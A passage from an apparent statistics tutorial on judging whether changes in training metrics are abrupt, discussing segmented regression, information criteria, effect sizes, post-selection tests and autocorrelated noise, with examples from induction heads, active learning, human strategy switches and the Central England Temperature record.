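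This approximation works best with many checkpoints and a clear bend. Otherwise, a bootstrap is safer. The researcher generates new series from the fitted lines, estimates the breakpoint in each, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the estimates as the interval. The new series keep the bends because the interval assumes that the breakpoint exists, whereas the test for a breakpoint simulates from a straight line.

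Neither interval covers variation between training runs. To measure this variation, Aoyama and colleagues repeated six of their configurations with two more random seeds. The standard deviation of the emergence point ranged from about 2% to 16% across these configurations.

Both kinds of interval can be narrower than the spacing between checkpoints. With a batch size of 512, the average emergence point fell between the checkpoints at 400 million and 500 million tokens, which are about 190 updates apart. The standard deviation between seeds was only about 65 updates. That precision depends on the assumption that the score follows straight lines between checkpoints.

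### Three lines also fit a gradual rise

A three-segment fit always has two breakpoints, whether the rise is sudden or slow. For example, a logistic S-curve centred on step 50,000 of a 100,000-step run, with a transition width of 22,000 steps, is a gradual change by most standards. With closely spaced checkpoints, the best three-segment fit to this curve has breakpoints near steps 39,000 and 61,000 and explains 99.9% of the variance. If the curve is 100 times steeper, the breakpoints are about 260 steps apart. Both curves have an emergence point under the definition that Aoyama and colleagues use.

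The procedure returns an emergence point even when nothing emerges, so Aoyama and colleagues had to use another method to exclude the runs with very short contexts. With so few tokens to attend to, a head can get a high score by chance. They simulated random attention to find how high a score would have to be to stand out from chance. The threshold was 0.72 for contexts of 4 tokens, 0.35 for 8, and 0.16 for 16.

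The distance between the fit's two breakpoints estimates how long the rise took. The slope that Aoyama and colleagues report is harder to interpret, because a rise of 0.2 over 100 steps has the same slope as a rise of 0.8 over 400 steps. To claim that a rise was abrupt, they would need to report its duration and compare the three-line fit with a smooth curve. They use "emergence", "phase change" and "phase transition" interchangeably, but their fit supports only "emergence".

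Another experiment by Aoyama and colleagues comes closer to the physicist's meaning, because it varies a condition that stays fixed during training. They trained 60 models on artificial text, varying how often a token reappears and how reliably it is followed by the same token as before. Induction heads formed only when both were high enough. They described this boundary with an S-curve, in which the predicted final score rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as reliability increases by a factor of about 2.3. All 60 models were the same size, so the experiment didn't test whether the boundary sharpens in larger models.

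### Letting the data choose the number of breakpoints

Machnio, Nielsen and Ghazi (2026) used a stricter procedure in *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning*. In active learning, an algorithm chooses which examples humans label next, so the horizontal axis is the number of labelled examples rather than the training step. Machnio and colleagues tracked four components of a theoretical limit on the model's error, including how poorly the labelled examples represent the full dataset. They fitted hinges to each component and used BIC to choose the number of breakpoints.

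They count a breakpoint as a phase transition only if at least two of the four components change slope significantly near it and a different component becomes the largest on a common scale. This rule keeps them from counting a chance bend in one noisy series as a phase transition.

It gives less protection against mistaking smooth change for abrupt change. One component is proportional to 1/√m, where m is the number of labels, and a segmented fit will still show slope changes in this smooth curve. A change in which component is largest is no better evidence of abruptness, because two smooth curves can cross.

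BIC also didn't determine the number of phases. Machnio and colleagues fitted one to five segments to data from four experiments and chose three each time, as a simpler description of the main phases. That is reasonable for a summary, but BIC kept improving up to five segments in all four experiments. For CIFAR-100, a standard set of labelled images, it fell from −34,349 with three segments to −35,103 with five (lower is better). BIC would also keep improving with each added segment if the underlying curve were smooth.

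The breakpoints may still be useful. With three segments, they fall at 6,700 and 37,900 labels for CIFAR-100, and at 700 and 11,000 when the model starts from pretrained image features. Machnio and colleagues found that the ranking of labelling strategies changed most around the breakpoints. They also found that switching strategy there worked better than using one throughout, though a gradual change could produce both results.

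### How the axis changes the picture

In the worked example, the score rises for 400 steps. Its transition width is 320 steps, from step 1,040 to step 1,360. The share of the horizontal axis that this takes up depends on the length of the run and the scale:

| Horizontal axis | 2,000-step run | 100,000-step run |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 16% | 0.32% |
| Logarithmic, starting at step 1 | 3.5% | 2.3% |

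On a linear axis, the rise looks like a slope in the shorter training run and a vertical jump in the longer one, although the two runs have identical scores up to step 2,000. Calling a change abrupt because it took up less than 1% of training is therefore a judgment that depends partly on how long training continued afterwards.

A logarithmic axis is less sensitive to the length of the run but much more sensitive to when the change happens, so the same rise looks more sudden the later it begins. Its transition width would take up 17% of the axis if it began at step 10 of the 100,000-step run, but less than 0.1% if it began at step 50,000.

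Within a run that keeps its batch and context sizes constant, switching from steps to tokens only rescales the axis. Between runs that differ in either size, the switch can change which transition looks slower. At a context size of 1,024, a transition 320 steps wide covers about 5 million tokens with a batch size of 16 and 168 million with a batch size of 512. It is best to report the width in both steps and tokens, along with the length of the run.

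The choice of a linear or logarithmic axis affects the fit as well as the plot. A metric that follows a straight line on a logarithmic axis needs no breakpoints there, but on a linear axis, with enough checkpoints and little noise, BIC would select a fit with several segments.

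## Step, line or S-curve: strategy switches in people and networks

In *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks*, Löwe, Touzo and colleagues (2024) compared a smooth curve with a step and a straight line as descriptions of how people and small neural networks learned the same task. They wanted to know whether the sudden improvements that people experience as insights can also occur in a network that learns through gradual adjustments.

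### A hidden rule about colour

In each trial, each of the 99 participants saw a cloud of moving dots and pressed one of two keys. The correct key depended on the direction the dots moved. In the easiest trials, 45% of the dots moved together, and in the hardest only 5% did. The dots were also either orange or purple. At first the colour was random, but halfway through the experiment it began to predict the correct key perfectly, and the participants were not told about this change.

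Before that point, people chose the correct key in only 60% to 63% of trials at the two hardest levels, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy at these levels was stable, so a later improvement was probably due to colour. Löwe and colleagues therefore tracked accuracy in the hardest trials.

They trained 99 networks on the same task and matched each one to a person by adjusting the motion signal until the two were about equally accurate. A network has one input for motion and one for colour, and multiplies each input by a weight and a gate. Its decision is the sign of

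g₁·w₁·(motion) + g₂·w₂·(colour) + noise

After every trial, the training algorithm slightly adjusts the weights and gates and adds random noise to the adjustments. A penalty on gate size pushes the gate of a useless input towards zero.

The study also had several control groups. For 20 people and 99 more networks, colour never became predictive, so there was no rule to discover. Another 61 people did a version in which the hardest trials had no usable motion and gave no feedback. A further 29 didn't see the two hardest levels until the sixth block of trials. Many people in these last two groups still switched to using colour, so it is unlikely that feedback or long exposure to very hard trials caused the switches.

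### Three curves for each learner

Löwe and colleagues fitted a straight line, a step and a sigmoid (the S-curve introduced earlier) to each person's accuracy. They set the sigmoid's starting level, y_min, to the person's accuracy before colour became predictive, and estimated its final level y_max, midpoint τ and steepness s (1/w in the earlier formula).

The mean BIC across the 99 people was −6.7 for the sigmoid, −6.5 for the step and −6.4 for the line (lower is better). The protected exceedance probabilities were 1 for the sigmoid and 0 for the other two. An exceedance probability is the estimated probability that a model is the best description for more people in the population than any other model, and the protected version allows for the possibility that the models are equally common. A value of 1 therefore means that the sigmoid is probably the most common of the three, not that it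 fits everyone or fits anyone much better than the alternatives.

For the networks, the average BIC was −10 for the sigmoid and −9 for the line, again with exceedance probabilities of 1 and 0. Löwe and colleagues say that the sigmoid also did better than the step, but they give no figures for that comparison.

The differences between people's average scores are small. The paper also describes the step as having two free parameters in one place and three in another. On the usual BIC scale, each extra parameter adds a penalty of ln n, which is about 2 for a series of eight points, or ten times the reported gap between the sigmoid and the step.

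Each series probably has about eight points. Löwe and colleagues averaged accuracy over bins of 15 of the hardest trials. Those trials made up 30 of every 100, so each bin covers about 50 trials of the experiment, and the colour rule applied for 400 trials before the researchers revealed it. With 15 answers per bin and a true accuracy of 60%, each point has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Eight points this noisy can show that someone improved, but they give little information about how quickly.

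### A sigmoid can be shallow or steep

Löwe and colleagues interpret the preference for the sigmoid as support for their hypothesis that strategy switches happen abruptly rather than in "an incremental linear fashion", but this doesn't follow. Depending on its steepness, a sigmoid can be anything from almost a straight line over the whole experiment to almost a step. The model comparison shows only that some sigmoid fits better than the best line and the best step.

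The sigmoid's better fit than the step is, if anything, slight evidence that the rise took some time. If every switch were instantaneous, a sigmoid could match the step by becoming very steep, but its extra flexibility would not improve the fit.

Their second analysis is much more informative. They computed the slope of each fitted sigmoid at its midpoint, s(y_max − y_min)/4, and corrected it for how well the curve fitted. They counted a person as having switched suddenly if this corrected slope was steeper than every slope in the control group, which had no rule to discover. By this standard, 49 of the 99 people and 46 of the 99 networks switched suddenly.

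The control group shows how steep a slope can look through noise alone, because the same fitting procedure could also fit a chance jump there. The threshold for people is somewhat lenient because it is the maximum of only 20 slopes. A new person drawn from the control condition would exceed it about one time in 21. The threshold from the 99 control networks is stricter, and a new control network would exceed it about one time in 100.

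However, the controls never learned the colour rule, so the threshold can separate a steep improvement from noise, but a large, fairly gradual improvement might also exceed it, because the slope depends on the size of the rise as well as its speed. To test for abruptness, the researchers could simulate learners whose accuracy rises by the same amount at a steady rate, add the same noise and see how often their fitted slopes exceed the threshold.

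People's own reports give some independent support. In a questionnaire, 57 of the 99 said they had used colour, including 39 of the 49 whom the slope test classified as sudden switchers. The other 18 didn't pass the slope test. They may have learned gradually, or switched so early that the series contained little of the rise.

The networks show how a gradual learning rule can produce a steep rise. The adjustment to the colour weight is proportional to the colour gate, and the adjustment to the gate is proportional to the weight, so neither changes much while both are small. Once one grows, the other grows faster, until the errors shrink and learning slows down again, which gives the curve its S shape.

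The networks that later made a sudden switch already had larger colour weights when colour became predictive (1.2 on average, against 0.4 in the others), but their colour gates were close to zero, so the weights had no visible effect. Löwe and colleagues call this "silent knowledge". When they gave 99 new networks these larger starting weights, the share that switched suddenly rose from 46.5% to 70.7%.

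They also ran a changepoint analysis on the adjustments to the colour gate. In the networks that switched suddenly, it found a change at the onset of the colour rule, while the switch in accuracy came 175 trials later on average. The data changed at a single trial, when the colour rule began, but neither the data nor the learning rule changed when behaviour jumped.

### AIC, AICc and BIC

Let L be the highest likelihood that a model can reach, k its number of parameters and n the number of observations. The three most common information criteria are

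AIC = −2 ln L + 2k

AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

BIC = −2 ln L + k ln n

If the errors are independent and normal with constant variance, −2 ln L equals n·ln(RSS/n) plus a constant that is the same for every model. RSS is the residual sum of squares, the sum of the squared differences between the data and the fitted curve. The error variance counts as one of the k parameters.

AIC and BIC have different aims, as Ding, Xiang and colleagues (2016) explain in *Multiple Change Point Analysis*. AIC estimates how much information we lose by using a model in place of the true process, which makes it a criterion for prediction. BIC approximates each model's posterior probability in a large sample. If the true model is among the candidates and meets certain regularity conditions, BIC will select it given enough data, while AIC may still select one that is too complex, however large the sample.

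AICc corrects AIC for short series. Its standard derivation assumes a linear model with normal errors, so it is only approximate for a sigmoid. With eight observations, adding a fourth parameter to a three-parameter model raises the AICc penalty by about 9 points but the BIC penalty by only about 2. On series as short as those of Löwe and colleagues, the choice of criterion could easily change which curve is selected for an individual.

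All three criteria assume that the likelihood describes the noise correctly, including any correlation between neighbouring checkpoints. They also only rank the candidates, so one will have the lowest score even if all of them describe the data poorly.

### A comparison with 40 checkpoints

Suppose a team measures a metric at 40 evenly spaced checkpoints and fits a line, a step, a sigmoid and a spline. A spline is a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces, and this one has six coefficients. The scores leave out the constant that all four models share:

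| Model | k | RSS | AIC | AICc | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 3 | 4.0 | −86.1 | −85.4 | −81.0 |
| Step | 4 | 1.6 | −120.8 | −119.6 | −114.0 |
| Sigmoid | 5 | 1.2 | −130.3 | −128.5 | −121.8 |
| Spline | 7 | 1.1 | −129.7 | −126.2 | −117.9 |

The sigmoid's BIC, for example, is 40·ln(1.2/40) + 5·ln 40 = −140.3 + 18.4, which is about 8 points lower than the step's and 41 points lower than the line's.

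Half the difference in BIC approximates the logarithm of the Bayes factor, the ratio of how probable the data are under the two models. A difference of 8 therefore means odds of about 50 to 1 in favour of the sigmoid over the step, if both were equally plausible beforehand. The odds against the line are hundreds of millions to one. These figures are rough because they depend on the assumptions about the noise.

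The large lead over the line shows that the metric didn't rise at a constant rate, but it is almost no evidence of how fast the metric rose. Few people would call a change abrupt if it took 22 of the 40 checkpoints to go from 10% to 90% of its rise, yet a sigmoid that slow would also beat the line by about 41 points if its total rise were about 22 times the standard deviation of the noise. For a misalignment rate with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, that is a rise of 33 percentage points.

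The comparison with the step is more useful for judging speed. In the slow example, the step would fit far worse than the line, while in the table its fit is fairly close to the sigmoid's. If the curve is flat at both ends and centred on the middle of the run, the residuals in the table correspond to a transition width of about 3.5 checkpoints. The change was therefore fast relative to the run, but apparently not instantaneous. Scores from a single run can't establish a phase transition.

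### Choosing a smooth baseline

A straight line is a weak baseline because very few metrics change at a constant rate throughout training. A model that fits better than the line shows only that the rate of change varied.

A sigmoid is a better baseline for a metric that moves from one plateau to another. An exponential approach to a limit suits a metric that improves quickly at first and then ever more slowly, and some metrics are linear in the logarithm of the training step. When researchers don't know the shape in advance, they can use a spline, which doesn't assume plateaus or a single period of rapid change.

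In the table, the spline's BIC is about 4 points lower than the step's, even though the spline has three more parameters. A smooth curve with no particular shape built in therefore describes the data better than a jump does. The spline's BIC is higher than the sigmoid's because its extra flexibility reduces the residuals only slightly.

This comparison is fair only if the spline is flexible enough. A stiff spline can't follow a rise that lasts only a few checkpoints, so it spreads the rise over too many checkpoints and may overshoot on both sides. A step would then fit better even if the true curve were smooth. Researchers can guard against this by trying several levels of flexibility and by including a sigmoid, which can be as steep as needed to fit the data.

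If the step still has the lowest score, they can conclude only that any smooth rise was too narrow for these checkpoints to resolve. In that case, the sigmoid and the step have almost the same residuals. However steep the rise is, the step's BIC is lower by about ln 40, or 3.7 points, solely because the step has one parameter fewer.

### Why a changepoint's position is not an ordinary parameter

The table counts the step's position as one parameter, like each of its two levels. This is convenient but not really justified. The derivations of AIC and BIC assume that a small change in a parameter makes a smooth, measurable difference to the likelihood. In *The development of an information criterion for Change-Point Analysis*, Wiggins and LaMont (2015) explain that a changepoint's position violates this assumption because it has no effect on the expected fit if nothing really changes. Statisticians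 call such a parameter unidentifiable. The same problem undermines the F-test for a breakpoint.

Even when a break is real, its exact position is hard to distinguish from neighbouring ones. *The Multiple Change-in-Gaussian-Mean Problem* (Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz, 2024) rewrites changepoint detection as a regression with a step-shaped explanatory variable for each possible position. With 40 checkpoints, the variables for steps after checkpoints 20 and 21 have a correlation of 0.95. Ordinary variable selection methods struggle to choose between such similar variables.

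The search over positions is a further problem. Adding a useless ordinary parameter lowers −2 ln L by about 1 on average, because the parameter fits some of the noise. It also worsens predictions of new data by about the same amount, which is why the AIC penalty is 2 per parameter. Adding a useless break lowers −2 ln L by much more, roughly 4 on average with 40 checkpoints and known noise variance, because the algorithm picks the best of many positions.

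Wiggins and LaMont set their penalty at twice this average improvement, which they estimate by simulating series without a change and finding the best break in each. For 40 checkpoints, the penalty is roughly 8 on the −2 ln L scale. It grows extremely slowly with the series length n, in proportion to ln ln n when n is very large.

The modified BIC, which Zhang and Siegmund introduced in 2007, corrects the problem in another way. As *fastcpd* (2024) shows, it comes from approximating the Bayes factor between a model with m changepoints and one with none, using a prior on where the changepoints lie. For level shifts, the penalty is

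3m·ln n + Σ ln(nⱼ/n)

where nⱼ is the number of checkpoints in segment j. Each new level costs ln n, as in ordinary BIC. Each position costs 2 ln n, because a prior that treats all positions alike gives each one a probability of about 1/n. The sum adjusts for segment length, since a short segment gives less information about its mean. According to *A robust approach for estimating change-points in the mean* (2015), the criterion was designed for level shifts in independent normal data, so using it with other kinds of change requires further derivation.

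In the example with 40 checkpoints, the table includes a penalty of 2 ln 40, or 7.4 points, for the second level and its position. The Wiggins–LaMont penalty would be roughly 8, and the modified BIC penalty would be 9.7 for a break in the middle. Neither correction would change the ranking. They matter more when a step scores only two or three points better than a smooth curve, or when a series has several breaks and the missing penalty adds up.

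Wiggins and LaMont argue that BIC is unsuitable for changepoints because it can report too many or too few. Ding and colleagues prove that a penalty like BIC's finds the correct number of level shifts as a series grows without limit, and that one like AIC's doesn't, but Wiggins and LaMont are mainly concerned with series of realistic length. The BIC they criticise also penalises only the new level, not the changepoint's position. For 40 checkpoints, that halves the penalty to 3.7, which is clearly too low.

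BIC's penalty for the sigmoid is also too small when a metric never rises, because the midpoint and steepness then have no effect on the curve. A sigmoid can fit a chance jump in a flat series, so this could matter for the people in the experiment who never used colour.

### Measuring the size and speed of a change

A model comparison should come with an effect size, which measures how large or how fast the change was. Four effect sizes are useful for metric series.

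The standardised jump measures how well two neighbouring segments are separated. It is the difference between their means divided by the typical spread of values within them. When the spread is the pooled standard deviation, this is Cohen's d, which psychologists often use to compare two groups.

The share of change in a window is the fitted curve's change across a chosen stretch of training, divided by its total change over the run. A steady trend has 10% of its change in any tenth of the run. This measure is easy to understand, but it becomes unstable when the total change is close to zero. The researcher should choose the length of the window before looking at the data.

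A ratio of slopes compares the rate of change during the transition with the rate before or after it. This works for a metric that was already rising and then accelerated. If the metric was flat beforehand, the denominator is close to zero, so even a trivial rise can produce a huge ratio. Dividing the steepest slope by the average slope over the whole run avoids this problem.

The transition width of a sigmoid is ln(81)/s, because the curve reaches 10% of its rise when s(t − τ) = −ln 9 and 90% when s(t − τ) = ln 9. Unlike the slope at the midpoint, the width doesn't depend on the size of the rise.

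The following table compares the sigmoid from the example with 40 checkpoints, which has a steepness of about 1.25 per checkpoint, with a steady ramp that has the same total rise and the same noise:

| Effect size | Sigmoid | Steady ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised jump at the middle of the run | 5.8 | 2.5 |
| Share of change in the middle tenth | 85% | 10% |
| Steepest slope divided by average slope | 12 | 1 |
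| Transition width | 3.5 checkpoints | 31 checkpoints |

The last three measures clearly separate the fast change from the steady one, but the standardised jump doesn't, because by convention any value above 0.8 is large.

A width should also have a confidence interval. One way to get an approximate 95% interval is to fix the steepness at a series of values, refit the other parameters each time, and keep every steepness for which n·ln(RSS/n) is within 3.84 of its minimum. A step is an infinitely steep sigmoid, and in the example its n·ln(RSS/n) is 11.5 above the minimum, so the interval excludes an instantaneous jump. If the step had been within 3.84, the team could have reported only an upper limit on the width.

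The interval can also be open at the other end. When a run stops before the metric levels off, a slow rise to a high plateau can fit the data about as well as a faster rise to a lower one. The team then needs to train for longer or find an independent reason to set the plateau at a particular level.

### Cohen's d on a steady ramp

Splitting a ramp in half produces a large Cohen's d if the noise is low enough. Suppose a metric rises steadily by R. The means of the two halves differ by R/2. Within each half, the values are spread evenly over a range of R/2, so their standard deviation is R/2 divided by √12. Without noise, d is therefore √12, or about 3.5, whatever the slope.

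Noise with standard deviation σ reduces it to

d = (R/2) / √(R²/48 + σ²)

This still exceeds 0.8 when the total rise is more than about 1.6σ. If a misalignment rate has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, a steady rise of only 2.5 points over the entire run would produce a "large" d between the two halves, so a large d is compatible with even the most gradual change.

The effect size d is also too high if the researcher chose the break using the same data. In a series of 40 checkpoints with only noise, where the true effect is zero, the best break typically separates the two sides by about two standard errors. This corresponds to a d of about 0.6 if the break is in the middle and 1.5 if it is two checkpoints from either end.

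The same bias affects one of Löwe and colleagues' checks. They aligned the sudden switchers' results at their fitted switch points and compared accuracy in the bins just before and after. Accuracy rose from 62% to 83% in people (d = 2.34) and from 66% to 86% in networks (d = 2.6). But they had chosen each switch point because accuracy rose there. If someone's true accuracy stayed at 60% over eight bins of 15 trials, the largest rise between neighbouring bins would still average more than 20 percentage points. A sigmoid fit doesn't simply pick the largest rise, and the comparison with controls screens out many chance jumps, so the true increase is probably substantial. The measured increase at the switch point is still likely to be an overestimate.

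The reaction-time data are a better check because the fit didn't use them. People took an average of 972 milliseconds to respond just before the switch and 819 milliseconds just after it (d = 0.7). This supports a real change of strategy around the estimated time, but it doesn't show how many trials the change took.

### Correcting for the choice of break

Statisticians have developed tests that account for this selection. In *Testing for a Change in Mean After Changepoint Detection*, Jewell, Fearnhead and Witten (2019) present a solution for level shifts that works with the penalised squared-error cost that PELT minimises:

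1. Find the changepoints and compute the difference between the means on either side of one of them.
2. Vary that difference while keeping everything else about the series fixed, and note for which values the algorithm would report the same changepoints.
3. Assume that the true difference is zero, and compute the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one, considering only the values from step 2.

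The p-value now accounts for the algorithm's tendency to report breaks where the difference is large. *Exact Post-Selection Inference for Changepoint Detection and Other Generalized Lasso Problems* (2016) illustrates the benefit with 100 simulated points that contain one true changepoint. The detection method reports two changepoints, but only the true one has a small p-value after the correction. *Post-selection inference for quantifying uncertainty in changes in variance* (Carrington and Fearnhead, 2024) develops similar tests for changes in variance.

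Like the ordinary t-test, a corrected test can't distinguish a jump from a ramp. The method in *Computing Valid p-value for Optimal Changepoint by Selective Inference using Dynamic Programming* (2020) tests only whether the averages of two segments differ, without assuming that the true mean is constant within each segment.

These tests correct the p-value but not the estimated size of the jump. The simplest way to get a less biased estimate is to find the break with one part of the data and measure the jump with another. For a misalignment rate based on 400 answers per checkpoint, a researcher could use the answers to half of the questions to locate the break and the other half to estimate the jump. This removes the bias from sampling answers, but not the bias from real fluctuations in the model, which affect both halves. A second training run with a different random seed has its own fluctuations,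 but its change may occur at a different step.

Researchers can also use the simulations that estimate PELT's error rate on a smooth curve to judge the size of a jump. They record the standardised jump at the best break in each simulated series. If the jump in the real data falls well within the simulated range, the smooth curve is enough to explain it, however large the jump looks.

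## Correlated noise: the Central England Temperature record

Most of the calculations so far have treated the noise at one checkpoint as independent of the noise at the next. This is rarely true of a training run, and correlated noise can make a method detect changepoints where nothing has changed. Climatologists have the same problem, because the ocean responds slowly to the weather and carries warmth or cold from one year into the next. One of their most thorough comparisons of jumps, trend changes and correlated noise uses temperatures from central England.

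### Six models of one record

The Central England Temperature record is perhaps the world's longest series of instrumental temperature measurements. It starts in 1659 and combines readings from 15 stations in a rough triangle between Lancashire, London and Bristol. Shi, Beaulieu and colleagues (2022), in *Changepoint Detection*, analysed its 362 yearly averages up to 2020. The early values are less reliable because the instrumental records before 1722 don't overlap, so the compilers filled gaps with weather diaries and readings from Utrecht, and because most observers kept their thermometers in unheated rooms until 1760. Shi and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the years from 1772.

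They compared six models. In the two trend-shift models, each segment has its own straight line, and the lines can jump at a changepoint. The joined-trend model requires the lines to meet, as in segmented regression. A fourth model has the same slope throughout but allows jumps in level. The last two have long memory instead of changepoints, meaning the correlation between years fades so slowly that the temperature can wander for decades.

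Some of the models have independent noise, and others have first-order autoregressive (AR(1)) noise, in which each year's deviation includes part of the previous year's. Shi and colleagues scored all six models with BIC and converted the scores into probabilities. Each model gets a weight of exp(−Δ/2), where Δ is the gap between its score and the best score, and its probability is that weight divided by the sum of all six weights.

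| Model | Changepoints | BIC | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend shifts, independent noise | 1700, 1739, 1988 | 650.7 | 0.64 |
| Trend shifts, AR(1) noise | 1700, 1739, 1988 | 654.2 | 0.11 |
| Joined trends, independent noise | 1973 | 654.2 | 0.12 |
| Level shifts on one slope, AR(1) noise | 1988 | 655.8 | 0.05 |
| Long memory | none | 655.9 | 0.05 |
| Long memory with an AR(1) term | none | 656.8 | 0.03 |

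In Shi and colleagues' best model, the temperature falls at 2.7 °C per century until 1699, then rises at 2.6 °C per century until 1738, at only 0.2 °C per century until 1987, and at 1.1 °C per century after that. They think poor data probably caused the first two changepoints. The third is more robust, because the series from 1772 onwards has a single changepoint in almost the same place, in 1987.

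The score for the joined-trends model seems to be wrong. Shi and colleagues' log-likelihood and penalty formula give a BIC of about 660, which would reduce the model's probability from 12% to less than 1%.

The record is good evidence that warming accelerated late in the twentieth century, but much weaker evidence of a jump. The joined-trend model puts the change 15 years earlier than the others and finds no changepoint in the shorter series. Models that allow jumps can also find them where there are none. *Change point detection in ERA5 ground temperature time series* (Aghaei, Phillips and Kantz, 2025) fitted two unjoined lines to simulated series with a single steady trend. In about 20% of cases, at least one line sloped the wrong way, and a large jump between the lines compensated for it. The paper uses only joined lines for real temperatures, partly for this reason and partly because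 the physical processes are continuous.

### A staircase with a better score

Shi and colleagues also fitted a model with flat segments and independent noise, which is the model PELT is most often used to fit. It has seven changepoints, two of which isolate the exceptionally cold year of 1740, and its last three segments are successively higher.

This model has a BIC of 648.2, which is better than any score in the table. If Shi and colleagues had compared it with the others, its probability would have been about 0.70, and that of their preferred model would have fallen to 0.19. They left it out because earlier research had established a long-term trend in the record. They also used a second criterion, minimum description length, which measures how much computer memory it takes to store the model and its errors. By that criterion, the trend-shift model scores better, at 653.1 against 656.1.

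To test BIC, they simulated 500 series with a weak, steady trend and independent noise, both matched to the record since 1772. BIC selected the trend model in only 18% of them, and usually a staircase instead. The staircase's better score on the real data is therefore almost no evidence of steps.

Shi and colleagues also warn that the probabilities apply only to the models in the comparison, and the true process may not be among them. They think the final choice should combine the scores with knowledge of the physics and of how people recorded the data. For a training run, the equivalent knowledge would include the learning-rate schedule, the order of the training data and any changes to the evaluation.

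### Why random wandering looks like level shifts

In AR(1) noise, the deviation at checkpoint t is

εₜ = φ·εₜ₋₁ + zₜ

where zₜ is a new, independent disturbance and φ is the correlation between neighbouring values. The correlation between values h checkpoints apart is φʰ. With φ = 0.8, a third of a disturbance is still there after five checkpoints and a tenth after ten.

Such a series drifts above its average for a while, then below it. With φ = 0.8, it stays on one side for about five values at a time, compared with two for independent noise. These stretches look like segments with different means. Long runs of high or low values are very unlikely under a model with independent noise, so adding a changepoint improves the fit by more than the penalty.

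In the earlier example of 100 checkpoints of pure, independent noise, a break at a position chosen in advance improved the fit by more than the BIC penalty about 3% of the time. If the noise has φ = 0.8, a break in the middle does so about 44% of the time.

The result is worse if the researcher estimates σ² from the differences between neighbours. Correlated neighbours are similar, so this estimate is only (1 − φ)σ², or a fifth of the true variance. The penalty shrinks by the same factor, and the figure rises to about 73%.

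In *Distinguishing trends and shifts from memory in climate data*, Beaulieu and Killick (2018) measured how correlated noise affects STARS, a method climatologists have used to find level shifts. They simulated 1,000 series with AR(1) noise and a constant mean, and STARS reported shifts in 96% of them. Even with independent noise it reported shifts in over 34%, because it applies a test with a 5% error rate many times to each series.

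### Effective sample size

The mean of n independent values has a variance of σ²/n. With AR(1) noise, the correlations between the values add to this:

variance of the mean ≈ (σ²/n)·(1 + 2φ + 2φ² + …) = (σ²/n)·(1 + φ)/(1 − φ)

The series therefore contains about as much information on the mean as n(1 − φ)/(1 + φ) independent values, a number called its effective sample size. For 100 checkpoints with φ = 0.8, the effective sample size is 100 × 0.2/1.8, or about 11, and the standard error of the mean is three times what the usual formula gives.

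The Pacific Decadal Oscillation, a pattern of sea surface temperatures in the North Pacific, is a real example. Beaulieu and Killick analysed its yearly values from 1900 to 2016 and found a correlation of 0.55 between neighbouring years, which reduces the effective sample size from 117 to about 34. An earlier study had interpreted the series as a set of level shifts in the 1940s and 1970s, but Beaulieu and Killick found that AR(1) noise around a constant mean fits better.

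Saving checkpoints more often doesn't necessarily help. If the correlation depends on the number of training steps between checkpoints and decays exponentially, halving the gap raises φ from 0.8 to √0.8, or about 0.89. The same stretch of training now has 200 checkpoints, but their effective sample size is still about 11. The extra checkpoints help to locate a fast change, but they barely improve the estimate of the average level on either side.

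### Two sources of noise in a checkpoint series

Checkpoints from one run are dependent because each one starts from the weights of the last. If a few unusual batches of training data push a model's misalignment rate up by two percentage points, the next checkpoint keeps most of that increase. The increase may persist, or later training may gradually undo it, which gives a pattern much like AR(1) noise.

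Measurement noise, by contrast, comes from the evaluation, for example from the random sampling of answers. Drawing fresh samples at each checkpoint makes this noise independent between checkpoints. Researchers can estimate it by evaluating one checkpoint several times and computing the variance of the results. Because the weights are the same each time, this variance doesn't measure how much the model itself changes at random during training. To estimate that, they need more training runs with different random seeds.

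Measurement noise can also make the dependence look weaker than it is. Suppose the model's own fluctuations have φ = 0.8, and measurement noise makes up half of the total variance. Neighbouring measurements then have a correlation of only 0.4. Putting 0.4 into the formula gives an effective sample size of 43 for 100 checkpoints, but the true figure is 20, because the noise doesn't shorten the slow fluctuations. Correlations at longer distances reveal the error. Values two checkpoints apart have a correlation of 0.32, while AR(1) noise with φ = 0.4 would give 0.16.

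### Fitting breaks and autocorrelation together

The most direct remedy is to estimate the changepoints and φ in the same model. Lu, Lund and Lee (2010), in *An MDL Approach to the Climate Segmentation Problem*, developed a procedure for monthly temperatures. Without its seasonal terms, it works like this:

1. Choose a set of changepoints and fit the means or lines by ordinary least squares.
2. Compute the residuals and estimate φ from them.
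3. Fit the means or lines again, this time allowing for the correlation.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle, which usually takes only a few rounds.
5. Compute the penalised score, then try other sets of changepoints.

Standard PELT can't do the search in step 5 if all segments share one φ, because the best φ depends on every segment. Lu and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, as did Shi and colleagues. It repeatedly combines and randomly alters the best sets of changepoints found so far but, unlike PELT, isn't guaranteed to find the best solution.

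Beaulieu and Killick could still use PELT because they let φ and the noise variance change at every changepoint. They fitted eight models to each series: a constant mean or a trend, with or without changepoints, and with or without autocorrelation. They used PELT with the modified BIC to place the changepoints, then used AIC to choose among the eight models.

Earlier studies of the global temperature record had found three changes in the rate of warming, in the 1900s, 1940s and 1970s. Beaulieu and Killick included autocorrelation in the model and found only one, in 1962 or 1972 depending on the dataset. AIC favoured the model with autocorrelation for four of the five datasets, and BIC favoured it for all five. For the remaining dataset, AIC gave a probability of 0.98 to trend changes with independent noise, but the residuals of that fit were clearly correlated, which violates the assumption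 of independence.

A changepoint in such a model isn't necessarily an abrupt change. Shi and colleagues put the autocorrelation in the noise, so the mean jumps immediately at a level shift. Beaulieu and Killick instead made each value depend on the previous one:

yₜ = c + φ·yₜ₋₁ + eₜ

If c changes suddenly, y moves gradually towards its new level. With φ = 0.8, y covers 20% of the distance at the first checkpoint and takes 11 checkpoints to cover 90%. Anyone who uses this method on checkpoints should therefore plot the fitted curve before calling a change sudden. *Estimating breakpoints between climate states in the Cenozoic Era* (Bennedsen, Hillebrand and colleagues, 2024) applies a model of this kind to a 67-million-year climate record from the shells of seabed organisms, partly because the model allows gradual transitions. In the paper's simulations, a model with only level shifts performed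 poorly when the series was strongly autocorrelated.

### A jump can hide in the autocorrelation

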